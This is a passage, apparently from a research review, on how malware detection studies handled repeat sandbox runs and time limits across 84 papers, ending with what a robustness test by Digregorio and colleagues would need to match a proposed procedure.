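A review of 84 papers suggests that repeat runs were uncommon. About a quarter of the papers on malware detection considered running samples more than once, as did fewer than 20% of the papers that observed known malware. Detection papers averaged 1.24 runs per sample, apparently with one run assumed wherever a paper gave no number. Some repeats also changed the conditions. One study ran each sample for one, two and four minutes, and another opened suspicious documents once on Windows and once on macOS. Such tests can reveal hidden behaviour, but they can't separate the effect of the new conditions from ordinary variation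 between runs.

Researchers also gave little justification for their time limits. Several detection papers used limits of two to six minutes without a direct explanation, and the limits overall ranged from a fifth of a second to an hour. Most of the 84 papers appeared between 2006 and 2018, so current practice may be better.

The robustness test by Digregorio and colleagues comes closest to the procedure above of any published for behavioural detectors, and they released their software. To complete the procedure, they would need to add fresh control runs of the originals, a payload result for each verdict, and a count of the files lost at each stage.
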